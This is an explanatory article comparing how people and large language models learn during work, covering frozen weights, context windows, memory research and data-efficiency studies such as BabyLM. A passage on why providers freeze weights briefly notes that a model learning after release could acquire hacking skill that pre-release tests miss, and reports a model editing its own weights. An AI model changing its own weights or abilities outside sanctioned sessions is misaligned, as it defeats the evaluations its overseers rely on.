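# Learning while working: people compared with large language models

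## What online learning is, and why a language model's weights are frozen

Online learning is learning from each experience as it arrives, when performance already counts. People do it in almost every job. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does most of its learning in a training process that ends before the public can use it. It has to learn anything after that by other means, and researchers disagree about how well those means replace the online learning that people do.

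Suppose a firm edits reports for a property manager and gives the same work to a new employee and a language model, twenty reports a day for a month. After each report, a senior editor sends back comments. The client states rents in thousands, uses "unit" for a flat and never for a machine, and wants tenants' complaints left exactly as the tenants wrote them. Nobody has written these rules down, so the employee and the model must work them out from the comments.

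### Weights, training and the context window

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the right token a low probability. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it looks like this:

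θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L contains one slope per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step moves the weight to 0.78. After an enormous number of such steps, the information the model has learned about English or tenancy law is spread across the weights. Developers usually then train the model further to make it behave well, also before release.

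Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The network takes in text and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The update formula isn't used during this process, so the weights stay the same however many tokens the model produces. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism published by Transformer in early 2026, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

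During inference, the text in front of the model changes, though the weights do not. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens that a model can take into account at once, and according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes [the model's own reply](). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a window of one million tokens for each of the company's four latest Claude models. That is roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's beginner tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A model can do better at a task because of what is in its window, with no change to the weights, which is called in-context learning. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the window to "working memory", though a person's working memory holds only a few items at once, far less than a window can.

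### The test-then-learn loop

In most machine learning, called batch learning, developers collect the data, train a model on all of it, and then put the model to use. *Online Learning*, a survey by Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), contrasts this with online learning, which it describes as a loop, using a spam filter as its running example. When an email arrives, the filter labels it spam or not spam. The filter receives the true answer only after making that prediction. It then measures its loss, adjusts its weights and repeats the process with the next email.

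The filter is tested on each email before learning from it, so it never gets credit for an answer it has already seen. Its total loss over the whole run is therefore a sum of what *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls "out-of-sample" errors, meaning errors on emails the filter had not yet learned from.

The usual yardstick is regret. Write ℓₜ(w) for the loss that weights w incur in round t, and wₜ for the weights the learner actually had by then. Over T rounds,

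regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σ ℓₜ(w)

The second term is the loss of the best single setting of the weights, which is known only in hindsight. If the filter makes 60 mistakes in a thousand emails and the best fixed filter would have made 40, its regret is 20 mistakes. With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Early mistakes stay in the sum, so slow learning increases regret. The employee's early mistakes count too, because the client receives the first day's reports along with the later ones.

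Researchers now run this loop on agents, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions, such as running code or querying a database. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) traces the scheme to Dawid (1984) and Gama and colleagues (2013). In the paper, an agent gets a series of related tasks in random order and makes sixteen parallel attempts at each. The score for each task is the share of these attempts that succeed. The agent may store the attempts or update its weights only afterwards, and any further tries at the same task are practice that doesn't count towards the main score. The final figure is the average of the task scores, so it reflects what earlier tasks contributed to later ones.

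It also reflects what the agent could do already, and a good editor does well on day one without having learned anything about the client. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests from June, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every item. The gain on item t is the difference between the two rewards:

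gain(t) = reward with experience(t) − reward without experience(t)

If the model catches 70% of the errors when it has all the senior editor's remarks, and 62% when it sees each report without them, then 8 points come from learning on the job and 62 from what it could already do. One of the tests by Asawa and colleagues resembles the editing case. The system answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can run at most fifteen exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables change their names and formats, so some of what the system has learned no longer applies.

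### Continual learning and sample efficiency

Continual learning is often confused with online learning, but it is defined by what the learner retains rather than by when it learns. It means improving over a long sequence of experiences without losing what was learned earlier. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical version, in which tasks arrive one after another and the learner, on reaching task k, has little or no access to the data from tasks 1 to k − 1. It must still keep its total expected loss across all k tasks low. An employee who takes in every remark about the property manager, but forgets the rules of last month's client as a result, learns online and fails at continual learning. A company that retrains its model each quarter without losing earlier skills achieves continual learning without online learning.

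Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A spam filter that learns online and forgets nothing might still need ten thousand emails to learn a pattern that its user noticed after three.

### After an hour, a day and a month

An hour into the job, the employee and the model have each finished two or three reports. The employee remembers the gist of the remarks and may already have forgotten one. The model has retained more, because its context window contains every remark word for word, but it may still fail to apply them.

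If a report with its remarks takes up 10,000 tokens, a day's work comes to 200,000, a fifth of a million-token window. The model loses nothing if the firm leaves the conversation open overnight, but if somebody opens a new one the next morning, the model is back where it was before the first report. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that a model remembers nothing from an earlier conversation unless it wrote notes for itself. The employee comes back remembering most of what mattered without anyone having to arrange it.

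The window is full at the end of the fifth day. A month of 22 working days produces 4.4 million tokens, more than four windows' worth, so the software around the model needs a way to carry earlier information forward. One option is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the conversation that replaces the original text. Anthropic warns its users that compaction can lose details. Another option is a file of notes that the software puts back into the window at the start of each conversation.

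By then the employee no longer thinks about "unit" or about thousands. The employee has mostly forgotten the individual reports, and would gradually forget the rules too after long disuse (the journalist at Transformer passed calculus twelve years ago and would fail it now). The model's weights have not changed at all since the first morning. Everything it has from the month is in its context window or in the notes. This gives the model one advantage, because the notes can be kept when its maker replaces it with a newer version, whereas an employee's successor inherits the file but not the habits. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that prior conversations, and the background they have shared, can carry over to newer models.

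### Three places where experience can go

A language model system can store new experience in the context window, in notes outside the model, or in the weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems that learn after release along these lines, by how long the change lasts.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | In the editing example |
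|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends or the text drops out | The senior editor's remarks, word for word |
| External notes | A file or database outside the model | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it | A page of the client's rules |
| Weights | The network itself | Until a later update overwrites it | The model follows the client's rules with no reminder in view |

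A model can use experience in its context window on the next report, without any training. But space in the window is limited, so old and new experience compete for it, and Mirtaheri and colleagues note that the model spends extra computation processing the text. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the window, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and a change that helps with one task can hurt another.

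Notes last longer than a session, but they affect the model's work only when it reads them back into its context window. A person or program also has to decide what to write down. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, published in September, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent to make that decision. When a step goes wrong, a second, smaller model drafts a rule and predicts its effect. The agent can use the rule from its next step onward. The software clears this working copy when the task ends, and a stored copy becomes available for later tasks only after its predictions have held up in tasks other than the one that produced it. All weights stay fixed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 84.0% of attempts with this method and in 21.6% without learning across tasks. The result is relevant both to learning during a task and to keeping what was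 learned, but the agent attempted each task five times, so part of the improvement comes from practice on the same chore.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it uses none of the three places. By that standard, hardly any chatbot today is frozen, though a chatbot's weights normally are.

### Why providers freeze the weights

The plainest reason for freezing the weights is that one set serves everybody. When people complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that tens of thousands of identical servers all load the same unchanging file, in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. If that file were updated with the property manager's rules, a mechanical engineer on another continent would get a model that interprets "unit" as a flat. The provider could keep separate weights for each customer. That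 costs more and is harder to run, but engineering can reduce the expense. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained in place of the full model, takes no more memory than a short phone video, according to Transformer.

Updates can also damage skills unrelated to the new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If anyone can teach a model, people with bad intentions can too.

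Freezing the weights also keeps test results valid. Developers check a model's abilities and safety on the version they are about to release, and the results hold for users only if users get that version. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works with a security researcher and, simply by getting better at legitimate tasks, becomes skilled at breaking into systems. Tests before release would have missed this because the model developed the skill afterwards. Ordinary customers want stability too. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that developers can stay with a fixed version because a new model may improve on most measures and still do worse on some tasks.

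Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the company will never update the weights behind an existing model name and that an improved version will get a new name. The surrounding software, such as safety filters, may still change and cause small differences in behaviour. Other model names are meant to be reassigned to new models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company switched the model behind its "chat-latest" label on 24 November and will keep doing so regularly. After such a switch, the user gets a different set of weights that the provider trained elsewhere, not the old set updated by learning from the user's work.

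None of this makes freezing necessary. Hou and colleagues list ending learning before release among the design choices of the field's early setting. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, November 2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited them by its own reasoning, without gradient descent. Given its graded answers and the means to run itself, the model found the cause of its failures and changed the weights responsible, which raised its accuracy on problems it had never seen by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or broke themselves. The model keeps what it learned because the gain stays in the weights, but it made the edits in sessions set aside for the purpose, not while working for a client.

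### The claimed human advantage

The claim is that people improve at a task while doing it, keep the improvement, and need few examples. On this view, a language model with frozen weights does worse than people in all three respects, and some researchers consider this the main obstacle to general-purpose AI.

The test-then-learn loop measures learning during a task. For the two editors, it measures whether the tenth report is better than the first because of the nine before it. Frozen weights don't prevent this, because the context window can carry the remarks forward.

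Whether learning has lasted shows only after a break. The fair test is to close the conversation, wait, and hand over another of the client's reports. The frozen weights matter most here, and the model depends on its notes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that models have a hard boundary between the present context and the weights, while human memory systems overlap, with changes in the connections between nerve cells that last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. According to the essay, current models are weakest at building on earlier tasks to learn later ones faster, as the employee might with the next property manager.

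Whether the employee or the model learns from less data depends on when we start counting. We can start on the first morning of work and compare how many of the senior editor's remarks each needs before getting the rents right. We can also include everything each learner took in before that morning, which was a childhood, a schooling and some years of reading for the employee, and far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime for the model.

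## How people learn during a task

On a new employee's first morning, a senior editor mentions that a client states rents in thousands. For a few seconds, the employee holds the remark in working memory, which has room for only a few items. By the afternoon, the employee relies on the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, to remember it. Months or years later, the employee may recall it without the hippocampus, from connections in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. People tend to learn faster at every stage when they already know something about the subject.

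### Working memory and chunks

People lose new information from short-term memory after about 15 to 20 seconds unless they keep repeating it to themselves, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller roughly estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) brought together evidence that the limit is closer to four chunks. A chunk is a group of things that a person remembers as one unit, such as the letters C, A and T in the word "cat". Cowan's figure applies when people can neither rehearse the items nor group them. Someone who repeats back a seven-digit phone number is probably holding two or three groups of digits.

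Psychologists still disagree about how working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, from 2025, describes two camps. One holds that working memory has about four slots that each store one item precisely, and that people guess about anything that didn't get a slot. The other holds that any number of items can share a single pool of resources, so each additional item makes the rest less precise.

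People also mix up the items they are holding in working memory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each. They made more errors on longer lists, and the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. They remembered the words but not where each one belonged. Similarly, an employee might remember that one client states rents in thousands and another in full, but confuse which client does which.

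Chunking gets round the limit. The best-known demonstration is from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each from memory. Of about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage came from extensive knowledge of chess, since his short-term memory was ordinary.

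Chase and Simon found the chunks by timing the players as they put pieces down. Players placed pieces from the same chunk in quick succession, and a pause of more than two seconds meant they were retrieving the next chunk. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a king in its usual defensive corner.

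If everyone can hold the same number of chunks in memory, the three players should have recalled equal numbers, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the others between five and six. Chase and Simon suspected that the master was also working out where pieces ought to be, or was organising small chunks into larger ones. Later experiments on a computer screen support the second explanation, because players usually recalled no more than three chunks, and masters placed as many as 15 pieces as a single chunk.

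The result for random boards, which came from only three players, also needs correcting. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled studies of chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered shuffled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. This supports the chunking theory, because even a shuffled board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and experts know more patterns.

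### How experts use long-term memory while they work

Chunking alone can't explain the most extreme performances. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) had one person practise recalling digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits this person could repeat after hearing them once rose from 7 to 79.

Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, explains how such people remember digits. They turn the digits into something meaningful, so that 4, 6, 4 might become the start of a time for a ten-mile run, 46 minutes and forty-odd seconds. They then attach each group to a place in an imagined layout, and they recall the group when they return to that place. The digits are stored in long-term memory, which psychologists had thought was too slow and unreliable for this task.

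Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) extended this idea to experts in general and called it long-term working memory. On their account, experts store the intermediate results of a task in long-term memory, together with cues they can produce again later. Some of the best evidence comes from interruptions. Most interruptions do no harm to chess players' memory of a position, and long, demanding ones do only a little, whereas a distraction should erase a position held in mind by rehearsal. Storage in long-term memory also lets an experienced editor take a phone call halfway through a report and then continue where they left off.

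Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed the rival explanation, template theory, in which chess masters know large patterns of perhaps a dozen pieces, with empty slots they can fill very quickly with details of the current position. Delaney notes that researchers have trouble choosing between the theories, partly because Ericsson and Kintsch stated theirs only in words and its predictions are sometimes vague.

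On either theory, the extra memory covers only what the expert has practised. A memory performer named Rajan, who had trained on digits, learned to recall 26 arbitrary symbols after eight practice sessions, but only by first practising how to translate them into digits. Ericsson and Harris (1990) spent 50 hours teaching a woman who knew no chess to memorise positions. She learned to put the pieces back but couldn't use those memories to play chess. A language model's context window, by contrast, takes in an unfamiliar text as completely as a familiar one.

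### A fast memory and a slow one

Much of what psychologists know about the next stage began with studies of HM, a patient whose surgeons had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain. HM's intelligence and older memories seemed intact, but HM could barely remember anything from after the operation or from the weeks and months before it. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn some things gradually, such as how to trace a figure while watching their hand in a mirror.

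McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, point to animal experiments which show that a memory must change its form or location over time, and that old memories are not simply tougher than new ones. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a box where they had received shocks. When experimenters damaged the hippocampus within a day, the rats showed no sign of remembering the box. Rats that had the same operation some weeks after the shocks remembered it much better, even though more time had passed.

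McClelland and colleagues concluded that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores the details of a single event. The cortex changes its connections only slightly with each experience and gradually learns what many experiences have in common.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons why the cortex has to be slow. The first is statistical. A single experience may be unusual, and a learner that takes small steps averages over many of them. The simplest learner of this kind works as follows, with η again standing for the learning rate:

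estimate(new) = estimate(old) + η · (observation − estimate(old))

Suppose the client's reports average 13 pages, the employee's estimate is correct, and a 40-page report arrives. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate jumps to 26.5 pages, which is wrong for nearly every report to come. With a rate of 0.05, it moves only to 14.35. The second reason for learning slowly is that the right strength for each connection depends on all the others, so a large change made to fit one new item can wreck existing knowledge. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it also occurs in artificial networks.

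An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to learn from that one encounter to stay away. The hippocampus makes this possible by giving each experience its own pattern of active nerve cells, distinct even from the patterns for similar experiences. It strengthens the connections among those cells, so that the part of the pattern for the watering hole can later reactivate the part for the lion.

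The brain then moves knowledge from the fast system to the slow one by replay. While a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that fired one after another along a route fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. These bursts spread to the cortex, and the brain can replay one event many times in a single night. According to the theory, the brain mixes these replays with older memories, so that the cortex learns the new material without losing the old. When researchers disrupted the bursts in rats, the animals were significantly worse at forming lasting memories. The brain more often replays places where the animal found a reward, and it sometimes joins pieces of different routes into a shortcut.

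McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as "the teacher" of the cortex. Some patients with hippocampal damage have lost memories going back 15 years or more, which suggests that transferring memories from the hippocampus to the cortex can take that long.

Replay is mainly relevant to how people keep what they have learned, the second of the three claimed advantages. While the employee sleeps, their brain does some of the work of retaining what they learned that day, without being prompted. A model with frozen weights has no such process. However, the evidence for replay comes mostly from rodents, and nobody can observe an editor's brain replaying a particular remark about rents.

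### Learning from a single example

To store an event that happens once, the hippocampus must be able to change its connections after one occurrence. The standard account of learning in nerve cells doesn't allow for this, because in that account a connection strengthens when two cells repeatedly fire within milliseconds of each other. Animals, however, act over seconds and minutes, according to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, a 2024 review.

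Bittner and colleagues (2017) found a mechanism in mice that could explain how people learn during a task. They studied place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. As mice ran on a treadmill, the researchers injected current into silent cells to trigger a long electrical signal called a plateau potential. On later laps, the cells fired near the spot where the signal had occurred, in some cases after a single signal. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* (2023) explains that the signal changes connections from cells that were active within several seconds of it, so the cell can link events that happen seconds apart.

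The same thing seems to happen without any injected current. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, from 2022, describes recordings from mice as they learned, in which previously silent cells acquired their places in one lap. On average, a cell had been active at that spot on only about one earlier lap, so there was little gradual build-up. This happened after nearly 23 laps on average, so the mouse took longer to build up its map than a single cell took to acquire its place.

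The classic evidence that people can learn from a single example comes from Carey and Bartlett (1978), who used the made-up colour word "chromium" for olive green. A nursery teacher asked three- and four-year-olds to bring the chromium tray, not the blue one. About a week later, many of the children had learned something about the word from that one request, though often only that it was a colour and not which one. The contrast with blue gave them a strong hint, and they already knew how colour words work. Children also create many of their own opportunities to learn. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, argues that children learn language quickly, and from far fewer words than a model trains on, partly because they point at things, handle them and crawl towards whatever is new.

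Tse and colleagues (2007) tested how much existing knowledge helps rats learn. They spent several weeks teaching rats to match each of six flavours of food with a particular spot in an arena. The rats then learned two new flavours at two new spots in a single trial. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs, so the cortex must already have been able to store the memories without it. Rats that had the operation three hours after the trial did not remember them. Rats in an arena where the pairs kept changing had nothing stable to build on and failed to learn.

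Two days is very fast for a system that supposedly needs weeks or years, so Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory to say that the cortex can learn quickly when new information agrees with what it already contains. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a similar effect in mathematics, where someone who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. An employee who has already edited for three landlords needs to hear about "unit" only once, because the remark fits into knowledge that took years to build. Such fast learning supports the third claimed advantage, learning from little data, only if we don't count those years.

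### The practice curve

Knowing the client's rules doesn't yet make the employee quick. Speed comes with repetition, and for about a century psychologists have plotted how. A common description is the power law of practice:

T = aN^(−b)

T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies the time by 2^(−b), whatever the starting number. If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the time by about 20%.

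If the first report takes the employee 30 minutes, the second takes 24, the fourth about 19 and the eighth about 15. At twenty reports a day, the last report in a month of 22 working days is the 440th, and it takes just over four minutes. The time falls by six minutes between the first report and the second, but by only about one minute over the last 220 reports of the month.

Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) found curves of this shape in tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving theorems in geometry, and many psychologists came to treat the power law as a general fact about learning. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) objected that most of these curves were averages over several people. When they looked at individuals, an exponential curve usually fitted better:

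T = c + k · e^(−rN)

Here c is the fastest time the person will reach, k sets how far above c the person starts, and r is the rate of learning. On this curve, each attempt cuts the remaining time above c by the same proportion, whereas on a power curve that proportion keeps shrinking.

Averaging exponential learning curves can produce a curve that resembles a power law. Suppose two employees both start out taking 20 minutes longer than their best time to write a report. One halves this excess with every report, and the other halves it every ten reports. Their average excess falls by 28% with the first report but by only 7% with the eleventh, because by then the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain. The percentage improvement in the average shrinks with practice, as it would under a power law, even though each person's own percentage improvement stays constant.

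Individual curves can also jump when someone discovers a better method, and averaging smooths out these jumps. The dispute doesn't affect the main finding, that people get faster while doing the work and that most of the gain comes early. This finding supports the first claimed advantage, learning during a task. However, the dispute does mean that a group's curve is a poor guide to how a particular employee will improve within a week.

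### A video game without familiar cues

People usually work out how to play a new video game in a minute or two. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines how much of this speed comes from what players already know. The researchers built a game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a hostile pink creature, fetch a key and reach a door, but they told the players none of this. They then redrew the game in several ways, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

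| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the creature | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
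| Objects drawn as plain blocks and hidden among many decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block opened another. With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was.

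The most general knowledge mattered most. Players did worse when they couldn't rely on the idea that distinct things are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, than when they didn't know what a key was. Dubey and colleagues note that babies acquire these ideas in roughly the order of their importance to players, with a basic notion of objects by two months and quick recognition of particular objects only at around 18 to 24 months. Knowledge of the physical setting mattered less. Players took about three minutes whether gravity pulled sideways or the arrow keys worked in reverse.

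The researchers also trained a program that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error. It couldn't solve the full game, so they used a smaller one. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions and a disguised version of it in about 6,500. The program needed about four million for either version, several hundred times as many as people needed even with the disguise. Even in the hardest version of the full game, 20 minutes of human play at the same pace would come to about 60,000 actions.

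Prior knowledge explains much of why people need so little experience, but the experiment doesn't show what explains the rest. Even with every visual cue hidden, the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. They may also have better ways of learning than the 2018 program. That program is a poor proxy for a current language model, which was trained on text about keys, doors and many video games before it plays a new one.

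### What people are bad at

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Experts have this weakness too. Delaney cites a study of chess masters whose first reading of a position kept them thinking along familiar lines.

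People forget quickly when the material means little to them. In one experiment Delaney describes, people had forgotten half of a list of word pairs 48 seconds after learning it. The employee will remember rules that make sense much better, but may still have to look up a client's reference numbers every time.

New learning can also disturb old learning. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) found that the mechanism that sets the location where a place cell fires in one go can also shift that location in a cell that already has one, because it weakens strong connections and strengthens weak ones. The brain avoids the wholesale loss that can occur in an artificial network, but an editor who switches to a client with the opposite conventions will make mistakes for a while, and may make more after switching back.

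People read slowly. An adult reads around 250 words a minute, so reading the three copies of *Moby-Dick* that fit into a million-token context window would take about forty hours. The reader would then remember the plot but very little of the wording.

People also cannot copy a skill into another person's head. Much of an expert's skill is hidden even from the expert, who cannot put it into words. Chase and Simon observe that a master "sees" the right move where a beginner would have to work it out, and that the master sees it too quickly to describe how. The employee's successor has to develop speed and an eye for errors from the first report onwards. In contrast, once a provider has trained a skill into a model's weights, every server that loads those weights has the skill.

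## How much data people and language models need

A provider has to train a skill into a model only once, but the training takes far more text than anyone could read. Reading ten trillion tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 50,000 years. The employee at the editing firm had heard and read perhaps 200 million words before starting the job. This difference is the main evidence for the third claimed advantage, learning from little data, but its size depends heavily on what we count.

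### Counting the words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) sets rough bounds on how much language people take in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child in a home with little talk may hear a tenth of that. By the age of 20, someone who grew up surrounded by talk has heard about 200 million words, and perhaps 400 million counting what they read, if they read two or three books a week. The lower bound at 20, without any reading, is about 30 million. Frank put the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at 500 billion tokens.

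Later estimates have hardly changed the human figure. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18, or roughly 200 million tokens. The figure for models has grown enormously, and Patel puts it at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's leading models. His estimate is loose because many companies keep the number secret.

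| What the person has taken in | What the model trained on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million words (20-year-old who reads a lot) | 500 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 1,250 |
| 60 million words (five-year-old who hears a lot of talk) | 500 billion tokens (GPT-3) | about 8,000 |
| 6 million words (five-year-old who hears little) | 500 billion tokens (GPT-3) | about 80,000 |
| 200 million tokens (Patel's adult) | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
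| 200 million tokens (Patel's adult) | 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 30 million words (20-year-old who heard little and never read) | 100 trillion tokens | about 3 million |
| 100 billion tokens (Patel's adult, with sight and the other senses included) | 10 trillion tokens | 100 |

Some rows compare words with tokens, but this makes little difference because a word is only about a third longer than a token. Which person and model are compared matters far more, as does whether sensory input is counted.

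Comparing how much data people and models need would measure their relative efficiency only if both ended up equally skilled, and they don't. A leading model can discuss tenancy law in dozens of countries and write in more programming languages than any one person knows, so some of its extra text gave it extra knowledge. Frank also points out that researchers give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. Still, even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. According to Frank, models in 2023 that had trained on a human amount of text produced incoherent continuations at best.

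### Models with a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison cleaner by limiting the amount of data. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply text, mostly conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may use other text instead.

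*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits a model to about ten passes over its text, a rule that dates from the 2025 round. In 2024, entrants who used more computation tended to score higher. The organisers thought it implausible that a child could benefit from hundreds of repetitions of every sentence, and they didn't want the best-funded teams to win just because they had more money.

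The most successful entries have changed either the network's structure or its training task. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, alternated between predicting the next word and filling in blanked-out words. In 2025, the Strict-Small winner on language tasks blanked out more of the words that the model predicted poorly. Many other entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that orderings devised by hand have not reliably helped, but orderings based on the model's own predictions have had large effects.

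Progress has been uneven. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline for the 2025 entrants. The best version of this baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, higher than the winning entry's 58.4. The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the Strict leaderboard around September, when it had 55 entries. The highest score on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.5, where guessing would give 50.

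The models have done better on grammar. One common test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some of the 2025 models did about as well on it as one of Meta's Llama models with 70 billion weights, which had trained on vastly more text. All of them still fell short of people on a set of comprehension tasks.

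These results bear on an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits endlessly many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) credit the challenge with showing that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not in the way a child does. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical. They find that models trained on realistic text for children generally remain below human level in syntax, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects. They also object that ten passes over 100 million words give the model far more exposure than a child, who hears each sentence once.

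The most serious shortfall is in learning during a task. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the 2025 models with instructions in the context window, but had to abandon this because in-context learning didn't work robustly in models with so little training. They cite earlier research finding that the circuits responsible for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model therefore needs 12 to 25 times as much language as the adult Patel describes has taken in before it can start learning from a senior editor's remarks.

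### One more skill after an education

Comparisons that count all the language a person has encountered since birth don't measure how much more that person needs to learn the next skill. A month of the property manager's reports, with the remarks, totals 4.4 million tokens, which adds about 2% to the language the employee has already encountered. The employee masters the client's rules well before the end of the month.

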